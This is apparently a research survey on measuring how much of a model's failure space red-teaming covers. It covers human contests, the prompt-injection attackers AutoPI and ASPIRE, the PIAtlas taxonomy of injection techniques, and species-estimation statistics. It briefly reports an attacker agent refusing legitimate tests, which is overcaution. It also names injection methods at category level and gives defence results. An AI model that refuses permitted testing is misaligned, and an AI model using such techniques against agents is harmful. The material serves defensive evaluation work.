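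Much of this variety was built in, because the models had instructions to change the location under one strategy and the demographic group under another. *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to two more datasets and reports that geographic and demographic coverage increased about twentyfold on average. This ratio doesn't measure coverage as a share of known places or groups.

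The expansion filled some gaps in the human data. After finding that people had used coded language and visual similarity for sexual and violent content, Quaye and colleagues told the models to apply these strategies to stereotypes and hate as well. The resulting prompts would fill new cells on a grid of strategies and harms, but they would not necessarily reveal new classes of failure.

### What the seeds supplied

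Quaye and colleagues argue that combining human seeds and strategies gives more balanced results than using either alone. Prompts written without seeds had the highest rate on NudeNet but did badly on the other two classifiers, which they take as a sign of narrowness. This is weak evidence of narrowness because NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter both look for sexual content, so rates of 51% on the first and 2% on the second may mostly reflect disagreement between the classifiers.

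The design shows more clearly that people contributed working examples of harmless-looking prompts and the ideas behind them. The seeds also seem to have made the language models refuse less often. Without seeds, refusals limited the researchers to 150 prompts per strategy. Help Net Security reports a similar problem with Dreadnode's agent, which sometimes refuses to build legitimate tests because the underlying model classifies them as harmful. An automated attacker's safety training can therefore make it miss a whole topic, which people can cover instead.

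The method also inherits the limits of the contest. Quaye and colleagues warn that if the seeds lack variety, the expansion may repeat their biases instead of finding new weaknesses. An estimated 57% of the contestants came from North America. A language model can replace an American city in a prompt with one in Ghana, but it may not be able to predict what people there would object to in the resulting picture.

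### Deciding what counts as a failure

For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) ran a contest with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. The 524 identified participants, and others whose records lacked identifiers, submitted more than 26,000 pictures they considered harmful. The contest's form listed common harms such as violence and stereotypes, but participants could choose "other" and explain what was wrong.

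Some explanations described harms that the standard categories omit. A participant in Ghana objected to a picture of a man waving with his left hand, which the community frowns upon. Another, in the Indian state of Karnataka, asked for children greeting their elders with respect and got a child shaking hands, when the custom is to touch the elder's feet. Others flagged bad omens or violations of religious rules. These objections are informative, but their frequency is little guide to ordinary use because organisers had encouraged participants to draw on local culture.

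An automated classifier, ShieldGemma 2, rated 55.5% of the submitted pictures as safe. It checks only for violence, sexual content and dangerous content, so it has no category for culturally offensive gestures such as a left-handed wave. An evolutionary search with ShieldGemma 2 as its judge would tend to discard prompts that produced culturally offensive pictures. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, machines rated as safe 14% of the pictures that people considered harmful.

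It's less clear that these are new failure classes. The generator may draw a left-handed wave in the same way as any other wave, and only the standard for judging it has changed. Many of the other errors, such as replacing regional dishes with Western fast food, probably share a known cause, which is that the generator has too little information about the region. The participants added new criteria for failure, which a search cannot do if its judge has fixed categories.

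CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly argues that automation cannot decide which flaws to test for in language models, and that what counts as harm is often subjective and uncertain. It describes a red-teaming event at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where participants looked for behaviour that violated the model's documentation and had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to cause it. Software helped with the repeated testing, but a team of human judges spent the weekend reviewing every report.

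Once participants have explained a local taboo, developers can add it to the instructions for an automated judge and search for more examples, so people don't have to make every judgement themselves. AutoRedTeamer can already generate tests from the names of 314 risk categories, but people wrote those categories, and somebody still has to notice when one is missing.

### The overlap that nobody reports

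None of these studies reports which failure classes were found by people, by machines or by both. All the strategies in Seed2Harvest came from people, so a large overlap between human and machine findings is almost guaranteed. *Going PLACES* found that only 83 of its prompts also appeared in *Adversarial Nibbler*, but that figure compares two groups of people and counts prompts rather than mechanisms.

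Crucible has the best data for comparing manual and automated attacks, because its logs contain the text of both kinds of attempts on the same challenges. Researchers could sort the successful attacks by mechanism and count how many mechanisms each approach found. Mulla and colleagues explored several ways of categorising attacks, but they focused on automation because it predicted success better than the attack technique did.

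The success rates of 47.6% and 69.5% cannot replace this count, because they don't show whether people and programs find the same classes of failure. Suppose each finds five classes. A developer who stopped manual testing would lose none of them if the classes were the same, and half if they were all different.

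## AutoPI and ASPIRE, which count the kinds of attack that worked

AutoPI and ASPIRE sort successful attacks by kind, which the Crucible study did not do. AutoPI, released in November 2026, counts how many techniques on a published list succeeded at least once, for itself and for three rival attackers. ASPIRE, released in October 2026, counts distinct combinations of attack and harm and measures how evenly its successes are spread across them. Both systems test AI agents with prompt injection, and neither compares automated attackers with human testers.

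### A list derived from what an attacker can change

AutoPI takes its techniques from PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections that the same two researchers set out in *SoK*. They started from a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to forward some meeting notes, and asked what else in the injected text an attacker could change to make the model comply. Their six answers became the taxonomy's six classes.

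| Class | What the attacker changes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | where the text appears to come from | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | how easily a checker can read the text | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 7 | 32 |
| Scenario framing | the situation or role | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 3 | 18 |

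A technique is one way of making such a change, and a sub-technique is a recognisable form of that technique. For example, claiming authority is a technique of social engineering. One attack can combine techniques from several classes.

The researchers checked whether six classes were enough by going through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes. They placed 779 of them in the six classes and set aside 709 that describe something else, such as the attacker's goal. None needed a seventh class, but the researchers call six an approximation that new attacks could overturn.

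The classes describe how an attack is written, so they may not match failure classes. Ye and colleagues traced fake reasoning and ordinary injected commands to the same confusion about where text comes from. PIAtlas puts fake reasoning under structural spoofing and ordinary injected commands under instruction manipulation, so a single failure class can count as two.

### Labelling every attacker's successes

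*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines coverage as the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques with at least one successful attack. The full version of the system searches in three steps.

1. Try a fixed attack that comes with the benchmark, called the seed.
2. Have a language model write one short attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. For each attack that fails, write up to three variants of the same sub-technique, using a judge's notes on why it failed.

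The search stops at the first success and makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. It reworks failures instead of breeding from successes, so it isn't an evolutionary search, but the same coverage measure would work for one.

After the run, three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 read the text of each scenario's first successful attack and list the sub-techniques they find, quoting the words that show each one. A label is kept if at least two calls agree. The labelling model is not told which attacker wrote the text or what kind of attack the program requested. Rainbow Teaming instead kept the label of the cell it was aiming for. That method would have mislabelled 22% of the successes from AutoPI's sweep through the list, because they did not contain the requested technique.

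A label shows that a technique is present in a successful attack, but not that it caused the success. The seed is one fixed text, but it has labels for five techniques in three of the six classes. Researchers could remove the quoted words for one technique at a time and rerun the attack to see which techniques are necessary.

### Coverage and success

The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 949 scenarios in which an agent does office tasks in four areas, such as banking and travel. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before the attack, Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model improve attacks against the target. The success rate is the share of scenarios with at least one working attack.

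| Attacker | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Success, all areas | Success, three areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 3 | 5 | 5 | 10.4% | 24.6% |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 | 57.3% | 81.7% |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 | 84.1% | 96.9% |
| AutoDojo | 5 | 21 | 38 | not run | 62.2% |
| AutoPI, steps 1 and 2 | 6 | 26 | 54 | 24.4% | 50.8% |
| AutoPI, full | 6 | 31 | 78 | 42.9% | 73.6% |
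| AutoPI, reworking the seed | 5 | 20 | 35 | 68.2% | 86.9% |

For the success rates, each attacker was limited to the computing budget of full AutoPI, except AutoDojo, which used about three times its share. The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which the rivals got more attempts than an equal computing budget would have allowed.

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as full AutoPI but used far fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successful attacks used a claim of authority. The same trade-off appeared within AutoPI. With 529 attempts per scenario, the version that reworks the seed broke 67.0% of scenarios with 20 techniques, while the full version broke 42.9% with 31. A developer would prefer the first version for measuring how often the agent fails and the full version for generating varied attacks for training.

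The three rivals together covered 28 techniques, including three that full AutoPI missed. Those three and AutoPI's 31 make up the full list of 34, so every technique on it can appear in a successful attack on this target. Most of the earlier grids came with no evidence that every cell could be filled. Some of the 54 sub-techniques that full AutoPI missed may also work, because a search that stops at its first success on a scenario never tries the rest of the list there.

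The comparison is much weaker on Claude Haiku 5.5, a more resistant model from Anthropic. Damianakis and Psounis report that full AutoPI covered 25% to 400% more classes than its rivals, but it broke only 6 of 97 scenarios, and the rivals broke 4 or 5. The seed alone broke 4 and covered three classes, so full AutoPI's two additional classes come from two more successful attacks.

### The distance between technique sets

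Coverage counts a technique once, whether it appears in one success or hundreds. The mean Jaccard distance measures how much the techniques differ from one success to the next. For two successes with technique sets A and B, the distance is

1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is 1 minus the number of shared techniques divided by the number found in either set. Suppose one trivia question uses a false premise and flattery, another uses a false premise and time pressure, and a third uses only trick arithmetic. The first two share one technique out of three, so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The third shares nothing with either, so the other two distances are 1, and the mean is 0.89.

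Full AutoPI had a mean distance of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for PIMiner, 0.45 for AutoDojo and 0.33 for Climbing the Hill. Damianakis and Psounis note that part of the gap arises because AutoPI's attacks carry fewer labels. For example, if two attackers draw at random from the same ten techniques, one that uses a single technique per attack has an expected distance of 0.90, while one that combines five has about 0.65. That difference of 0.25 is larger than the 0.15 gap between AutoPI and PIMiner, so the gap may be weak evidence about which attacker has the wider range of techniques.

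### Circularity, and what the checks rule out

AutoPI writes an attack for each entry on a list, and the coverage score counts entries on the same list. AutoPI could therefore score well without being more varied in any other sense, and a rival would get no credit for finding unlisted ways to break the target. Labelling attacks from their text alone removes credit for techniques that AutoPI requested but did not use. But AutoPI still writes from the definitions that the labelling model later applies, which may make its attacks easier to recognise.

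An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique, so a further check compares equal numbers of successes. With 98 successes each, full AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4, AutoDojo 18.9 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. The number of successes therefore can't fully explain AutoPI's lead, but the lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5. A typical sample of 98 contained nearly all of PIMiner's techniques but missed eight of AutoPI's, each of which probably appeared in only a few successes. One wrong label can add a technique to the total, so requiring two or three successes per technique would make the count more reliable.

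The order reverses in very small samples. On the 41 contest scenarios that OpenAI also used for GPT-Red, full AutoPI broke 14, PIMiner 16 and Climbing the Hill 15. With eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI 8.8, because a typical PIMiner attack carried 5.2 technique labels and an AutoPI attack 1.6. Combining techniques in one attack therefore raises coverage in a small sample but lowers the Jaccard distance.

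Equal samples cannot remove the circularity, because they use the same list. To avoid it, Damianakis and Psounis used a measure that requires no taxonomy. They masked each attack's goal and measured the embedding distance between attacks. With their main embedding model, AutoPI scored 0.47 and PIMiner 0.45. With a second model, PIMiner scored 0.53 and AutoPI no more than 0.50. On scenarios that the seed had not broken, AutoPI scored higher with both models.

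The second embedding model is the more independent check, because *SoK* recommended the main one after finding that its clusters agreed best with the PIAtlas labels when it was instructed to represent rhetorical strategy. Length may also affect the measured variety, since Tava found that longer attacks tend to lie closer together in embedding space. AutoPI's successful sweep attacks had a median of 31 words, compared with 112 for PIMiner and 219 for Climbing the Hill. The embedding check makes it unlikely that AutoPI's variety exists only in its labels, but it doesn't show that AutoPI is more varied than PIMiner overall.

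A better test would be to sort every attacker's successes with a scheme that none of them had used, such as the 27 strategies from the contest. Another would be to train a separate copy of the target on each attacker's successes and see which copy best resisted new attacks. Damianakis and Psounis leave this kind of training comparison to future work.

### ASPIRE's combinations of consequence, method and source

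*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) classifies each test by its harmful consequence, its injection method and its source, where the agent reads the injected text. For example, an attacker might try to make the agent send an unauthorised email by disguising the instruction as a routine record in a calendar entry. Each combination of consequence, method and source that succeeds at least once counts as one vulnerability.

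ASPIRE uses two language models as planners. The first looks for consequences that no test has yet achieved, and the second retries attacks that worked, using new sources or methods. With both planners, 52.4% of tests on AgentDojo succeeded, and ASPIRE found 96 combinations across AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn. The first planner alone found 81 combinations with a 40.0% success rate, while the second alone found 24 with a 45.5% success rate. Ranking the planners by success rate would therefore have favoured the second, even though it found fewer than a third as many combinations.

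ASPIRE's success rates are not comparable with AutoPI's because they are calculated per test instead of per scenario. ASPIRE also writes the user's request, which can invite the agent to act on what it reads, whereas AutoPI has to use the benchmark's requests.

Nobody knows how many combinations are possible, so the 96 can't be converted to a percentage. Single features can be, but the percentage varies by feature. ASPIRE succeeded through all 27 sources and 60 of the 61 tools that read information, but with only 52 of the 90 tools that take actions. The last figure matters most to a developer who wants to know what damage an injection could do.

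Counting combinations also changes which defence looks best. PI-Guard, a filter that detects injections, reduced ASPIRE's success rate on AgentDojo the most, from 52.4% to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's request hidden to spot actions that don't depend on it, reduced the rate only to 51.0%, but it removed 18.8% of the combinations, compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. All six injection methods still worked against both defences.

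### Measuring evenness

He and colleagues use two measures of how evenly successes spread over K classes, where p_k is the share of successes in class k. Normalised entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln K

and ranges from 0, when every success falls in one class, to 1, when all classes have equal shares. The Gini-Simpson index is

D = 1 − Σ p_k²

which is the chance that two successes drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different classes. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, or 0.83 for six classes.

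Two invented sets of successes show how these measures can disagree with coverage.

| Successes in each of six classes | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20, 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

For the second set, entropy is ln 3 / ln 6 and Gini-Simpson is 1 − 3 × (1/3)². This set scores higher on both measures, although it misses half the classes. The first set is more useful to a developer looking for unknown weaknesses, if its five single successes are real. The second may be more useful as training data, because 95% of the first set is of one kind. Reporting coverage alongside either measure of evenness would let readers distinguish the two cases.

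The score also depends on K. Leaving the second set's three empty classes out of K would raise the set's entropy from 0.61 to 1, and the score would not show that those classes were missing.

ASPIRE publishes values for methods and consequences but not for sources. Across four attacker models, entropy over methods stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, while entropy over consequences ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. The consequence figures are more trustworthy because fixed rules check that the harm occurred, while each test's method label is simply the one its planner gave it. However, the consequence figures can't have been calculated directly over the 43 consequences that ASPIRE achieved, because an entropy of 0.90 over 43 classes would require a Gini-Simpson index above 0.9, and the reported index is 0.74. The figures probably use a few broad types of consequence or average over the benchmarks' seven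 areas.

### Six categories, and twelve findings called novel

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the framework from December 2025, uses a much coarser coverage score with six categories. A category, such as data leaks or misuse of tools, counts as reached once a single response exceeds a detection threshold. The framework found 47 failures in GPT-OSS-20B and reached all six categories. A set of attack templates and an automated attacker called AdvPrompter also reached all six, with 18 and 23 failures respectively. Human experts found 12 failures in five categories.

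The three methods that found failures in all six categories differ only slightly in how evenly they spread them, with a normalised entropy of 0.94 for the templates, 0.97 for AdvPrompter and 0.98 for the framework. The category count can still detect a search that has narrowed. Without its coverage constraint, the framework found almost as many failures, 44, but in only two categories. However, the categories describe what the target did wrong, so one attack mechanism could produce failures in all six.

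The researchers call 12 of the 47 failures novel. They measured distance from known prompts and had experts score each failure from 1 to 10 for how undocumented it was. They give no formula for the distance and no cut-off for novelty, so another team could not repeat the count.

Distance from known prompts is also a poor guide to which techniques a prompt uses. In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis grouped 4,663 attack templates by embedding. Pairs from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. The clusters reflected each benchmark's writing style more than the techniques.

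The framework's results also leave it unclear how much evolution contributed. In one table, removing evolutionary mutation reduces the total from 47 failures to 35 and the novel ones from 12 to 7. In another, where the system is built up in stages, the stage just before mutation already has 42 failures, 11 of them novel. The two versions without mutation appear to be the same configuration, so mutation added either five novel failures or one, depending on the table.

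A novelty claim would be more convincing if it named the closest known attack for each finding and explained how the mechanism differs. A good place to look for matches would be the collection behind PIAtlas, which contains 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets.

### Successes that fit no entry

Neither AutoPI's coverage score nor the December framework's can record a successful attack of an unlisted kind. In PIAtlas, an attack that passes no other test counts as a plain command, which is an ordinary technique of instruction manipulation. If a search found a new mechanism, the labelling model would probably label it as a plain command or as whatever familiar technique the text also contained, and coverage might not change. This default also weakens the evidence that six classes are enough, because a scheme that assigns every attack to an existing class will seldom appear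 to need another.

In *SoK*, a new class must work through a mechanism that no existing class covers, call for a different kind of defence, and appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents. These deliberately strict conditions keep the taxonomy stable, but a mechanism that a single search had just discovered would fail the last one.

ASPIRE is less limited to a fixed list of harms. Its exploring planner reserves one test per round for a harm not yet on the list, so the list can grow during a run. But if a test causes a different harm from the one planned, the evaluating model records that harm only in its notes, and the test does not count as a confirmed vulnerability.

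An "other" category could hold such cases. The labelling model could use it when no entry fits, when the three calls disagree, or when an attack still works after the words behind its labels have been replaced. People would then read these attacks, compare them with known ones, and test whether any that seemed new shared a mechanism. Some would be familiar techniques that the model had missed, and the rest would be candidates for new entries. If 2% of the 2,485 distinct texts in the AutoPI study went into this category, reviewers would have about 50 attacks to read.

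## Software testing as species discovery, and estimating what has not been found

An "other" category can hold successful attacks of an unlisted kind, but only after a search has produced them. Estimating how many kinds no search has produced is the same as the unseen species problem in ecology. Someone who nets 500 insects in a rainforest can estimate how many species they missed, mainly from the number of species they caught only once or twice.

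*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzz testing. Each test input counts as one animal, and its species is whatever the tester records about it, such as its path through the program or where the program crashes. Böhme's central hypothesis is that the rare species found so far carry information about the ones still missing, which must be rarer still. He ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had fairly low bias, which shrank as the number of inputs grew.

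The framework also addresses a problem that arose with the prompt grids, which is that nobody knows how many cells of a MAP-Elites grid prompts could fill. Similarly, a tester who has reached 60% of a program's branches doesn't know whether any input can reach the other 40%. An estimate of the reachable total would let testers measure coverage as a share of what can be reached.

In red teaming, the natural choice of species is the failure class. A fuzzer, by contrast, records a path for every input, so it collects species even when nothing crashes, and the chance of a new path sets an upper limit on the chance of a new bug. Tests of language models produce no comparable record, so the estimates have to rely on the failures. They also depend on how the failures are sorted, and ToxSearch-S showed that one archive can yield anything from 1 to 488 groups.

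### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

Suppose a team sorts 200 failures into 25 classes, and 6 of the classes contain only one failure each. A failure picked at random has a 6/200, or 3%, chance of being the only one in its class. If the failures arrived in random order, the last to arrive was as likely as any other to be one of these 6, so it had a 3% chance of belonging to a new class. The next failure should have about the same chance.

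The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation belongs to a class not yet seen, is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of classes seen once and n is the number of observations. Alan Turing and Irving J. Good developed it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Favaro, Nipoti and Teh, 2014).

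The estimate runs slightly high on average, because taking out one failure leaves a sample of 199 instead of 200. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses the method to study factual errors, cites a proof that the average excess is at most 1/n, or half a percentage point here. The estimate from a single sample can be much further off. The same paper gives a bound that holds for any distribution of classes. For 200 failures, it guarantees with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth. Guaranteeing an error below 3 points would take more than 28,000 failures. Typical errors are smaller. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the missing mass could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6%.

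The 3% is the chance that the next failure, rather than the next prompt, reveals a new class. If one prompt in ten causes a failure, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new class is about 0.3%. The 3% also doesn't measure severity, since an undiscovered class that makes up only 0.1% of failures could be the most dangerous.

### How many classes remain

A missing mass of 3% could belong to one class or to hundreds of very rare ones. The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of unseen classes, using f₂, the number of classes seen exactly twice:

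unseen classes ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With 6 classes seen once and 3 seen twice, the estimated minimum number of unseen classes is 36/6, or 6. If all the rare classes were equally likely, each with an expected count of λ in the sample, the numbers of classes seen zero, one and two times should be in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The observed 6 and 3 imply that λ is 1, so about 6 classes should be unseen. Real classes are not equally likely, and the rarest ones add more to the unseen group than to the other two. The true number is therefore usually higher, which is why *Knowing when to stop* (Hajič and Moss, 2025) describes the result as a lower bound.

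The team in the example has found 25 of at least 31 classes, or at most about 81%. Those 25 classes account for an estimated 97% of the failures that the search produces. Either figure could count as coverage, so anyone reporting one should state whether it refers to classes or to failures.

Both estimates depend heavily on how reviewers group the rarest failures. If a reviewer decides that two of the six singletons belong together, there are 4 classes seen once and 4 seen twice, and the minimum falls from 6 to 2. If the reviewer instead splits one of the pairs into two classes, there are 8 seen once and 2 seen twice, and the minimum rises to 16. False positives can also distort the estimates, because a harmless response that the judge flags by mistake may look like nothing else in the sample and be counted as a singleton. Checking every singleton and pair by hand would take little work,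 since there are only 12 such failures in this example.

### Capture-recapture with people and a machine

Another method uses the overlap between two independent searches. Suppose human testers find 20 classes, a machine finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The machine found 12 of the testers' 20 classes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all classes, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. The two lists together contain 20 + 30 − 12 = 38 classes, so about 12 remain unknown.

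Ecologists use this method with animals they catch, mark and release. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) traces the method's use in software inspection to work by Eick and colleagues, who treated each inspector's list of defects as one capture. It also gives Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples and gives an estimated total of 49 in this example.

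*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the method needs the number of classes that both searches found. No study of human and automated red teaming has published that number. Even with it, the estimate depends on the two searches being independent. This table lists some ways the estimate can go wrong.

| Situation | On both lists | Estimated total | True total |
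|---|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Another 50 classes exist that neither side can find | 12 | 50 | 100 |
| Four shared classes have different names on the two lists | 8 | 75 | 50 |
| The machine concentrates on what people tend to skip | 6 | 100 | 50 |

Shared blind spots, as in the second row, are probably the main problem in red teaming. The attacker is usually a language model trained on human writing, and in many of these systems people also wrote the list of styles or the starting prompts. If both sides test only text, neither will find a failure that requires an image. The estimate is also too low when some classes are easy for both sides and others are merely hard for both, because the overlap then consists mostly of easy classes.

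Naming errors push the estimate the other way, and they are a realistic risk. Contestants and OpenAI used different names for attacks that imitate a target's reasoning, so anyone comparing only the names would have counted one class as two.

These problems cannot be detected from the numbers alone. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs, and checked the estimates against the known true count. In a live test where the components that forwarded the logs were shut down and restarted, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 usable runs. In simulations with independent losses, it did so 95% of the time. That figure fell to 25% when actions that one of the three logs could not record were also a fifth more likely to go missing from the others, though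 the average interval widened only from 39 actions to 46. Theodoro concludes that one has to check the conditions by examining how the logs are produced. For red teaming, this would mean examining what the human testers and the evolutionary search had in common before trusting the estimated total.

### Evolved prompts are not independent draws

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. An evolutionary search violates both assumptions because it generates each new prompt by altering earlier ones that scored well.

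Breeding from rare failures can eliminate the singletons. In the example with 200 failures, suppose the search breeds from each of the six singletons, and each produces one offspring that makes the target fail in the same way. No class has now been seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass falls to 0% and Chao1 gives a minimum of zero unseen classes. Both estimates fall even though the offspring provide no information about other classes.

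A search can also become better at finding a particular failure as it goes on. Mutating a prompt from one cell may produce a prompt that belongs in another, so a class of failure that was nearly unreachable at the start can be a few mutations away after 1,000 rounds. The past rate of discovery then underestimates the future rate.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this problem, which they call adaptive bias, in fuzzers that save inputs reaching new code and mutate them. They found that estimators designed for random fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. This is less encouraging than Böhme's 2018 results with AFL, which is also adaptive. The later study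 deserves more weight here because it examined the bias directly, while the earlier one was a preliminary test of the whole framework.

Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* that estimates of the total reachable code also tend to be too low, possibly because of adaptive bias. They plan to test this explanation by comparing guided fuzzers with purely random ones. They will also test a proposed rule that the bias becomes negligible once the number of species seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. This rule may not carry over to prompts because, as the bred example shows, a search can copy a species seen once and turn it into one seen twice.

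Another kind of dependence, in which one input belongs to several species at once, makes the estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an input that enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 new pieces of code. The Good–Turing estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They count the inputs that contain at least one singleton instead of the singletons themselves, which gives 0.03. The same correction would suit AutoPI's labels, since a single attack can use five techniques. If all 6 singletons in the example came from one attack, the estimate would be 1/200, or 0.5%, instead of 3%.

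Nobody has measured how large these biases are for evolved prompts. The bias from copying rare failures seems likely to be the largest, since the search works by making such copies. A low estimate from a single evolutionary run is therefore weak evidence that few failure classes remain undiscovered.

### Restarts, shuffling and frozen attackers

A simple fix is to run the search many times from independent starting points and treat each run as one observation. A class counts once per run, however often it appears in that run. Suppose a team runs 20 searches, and 6 classes appear in only one run and 3 in exactly two. Chao2, the version of the estimator for this kind of data, multiplies the earlier result by 19/20 and gives a minimum of 5.7 unseen classes. A 21st run should find about 0.3 new classes, or one new class every three or four runs.

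Restarts make the runs independent only if nothing else links their results. Shelar and Desell ran ten searches for each version of ToxSearch-S, which would be a useful start, but all of them began with the same 50 prompts. An estimate from these searches would apply only to what the same search could find from those prompts in runs of the same length.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) measures how many of 95 known software vulnerabilities language models can rediscover. On average, one pass found 68% of the vulnerabilities that the same model found in four passes. Four passes by the strongest model found 65 vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models found an expected 68. Even so, 40 runs with the same information missed 11 of the 95. An estimate based on repeated runs of one attacker could easily overlook such vulnerabilities.

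When restarts would take too many resources, a team could adapt the method in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which predicts how fast a fuzzer will find new code. The method shuffles the results within each short stretch of a campaign, where the distribution changes little, and applies the usual estimator there. It then fits a line to the estimates, with both time and discovery rate on logarithmic scales, and extends the line to predict future rates. On four of five programs, its bias was at least ten times smaller than that of an existing method. Shuffling removes the trend within a stretch, but prompts that share a parent remain related, so the correction would probably be incomplete for evolved prompts.

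Either approach requires a log of every failure, because the final archive doesn't show how often each class turned up.

Good–Turing estimates are easier to make for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, because a team can stop the training and draw independent prompts from the finished model. Kwon and colleagues published cluster counts that allow a rough calculation. Stable-GFlowNet's 976 successes fell into 107 clusters, so at most 106 clusters had a single member, and the estimated chance that its next success would fall in a new cluster is at most 11%. Rainbow Teaming's 38 successes fell into 33 clusters, at least 28 of which must have had a single member, so its estimate is at least 74%, though its draws were not independent.

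However, the missing mass describes only the attacker's own range, so a low estimate does not show that the attacker is good. An attacker that had narrowed to one trick would produce no new classes, and its estimate would be 0%. The estimate should therefore be read alongside the number of classes found.

### What a search finds and what users meet

A developer usually cares more about failures in ordinary use than about the next result of a search. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula, singletons divided by observations, to reports from users. The result has a different meaning because the frequency of a bug now depends on how many people run into it rather than on how a fuzzer generates inputs.

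The difference could be large for language models. An evolutionary search might produce 90 failures with encoded text and only one with a false premise, because encoded text scored well early on. Few ordinary users send encoded text, but many ask questions with false premises, so the type of failure that the search found only once could be the one users meet most often.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the formula as a conservative upper bound on the share of users who will encounter an unseen defect. The bound holds on average, but not in every sample. They simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs, where the true missing mass was known.

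| User encounters | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the supposed upper bound was too low in 47% of samples. A developer who needs a limit that holds with high confidence has to add a margin for sampling error, and with small samples that margin will be much larger than the estimate.

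The method also needs data on what users encountered. Public bug archives don't provide this, because people rarely report a bug that is already listed, so most bugs appear once however many users they affect. Complaints about a chatbot would have a similar problem. It would be better to have reviewers read a random sample of real conversations, with suitable protection for users' privacy, and classify any failures they find.

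Attackers are a separate case because they look for failures deliberately. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee from a fuzzing campaign to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. An estimate from a prompt search would need the same condition. A low missing mass offers no protection against someone with a better attacker model, more time or a new idea, because they are sampling from a different distribution.

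### Prompts that fail only now and then

All these methods take the observed failures as given, but a test can miss a failure even when it uses a prompt that can cause it. Responses to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that causes a failure 1% of the time will pass five tries in a row 95% of the time.

In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how common such prompts are. They gave 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to two small open models, five times each at first and then 150 times each in a separate run.

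| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 responses | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 responses | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Unsafe responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |

Five responses per prompt were enough to measure the overall failure rate, which hardly changed with more responses, but not enough to identify all the prompts that could fail. For Qwen, the number identified doubled from 771 to 1,554.

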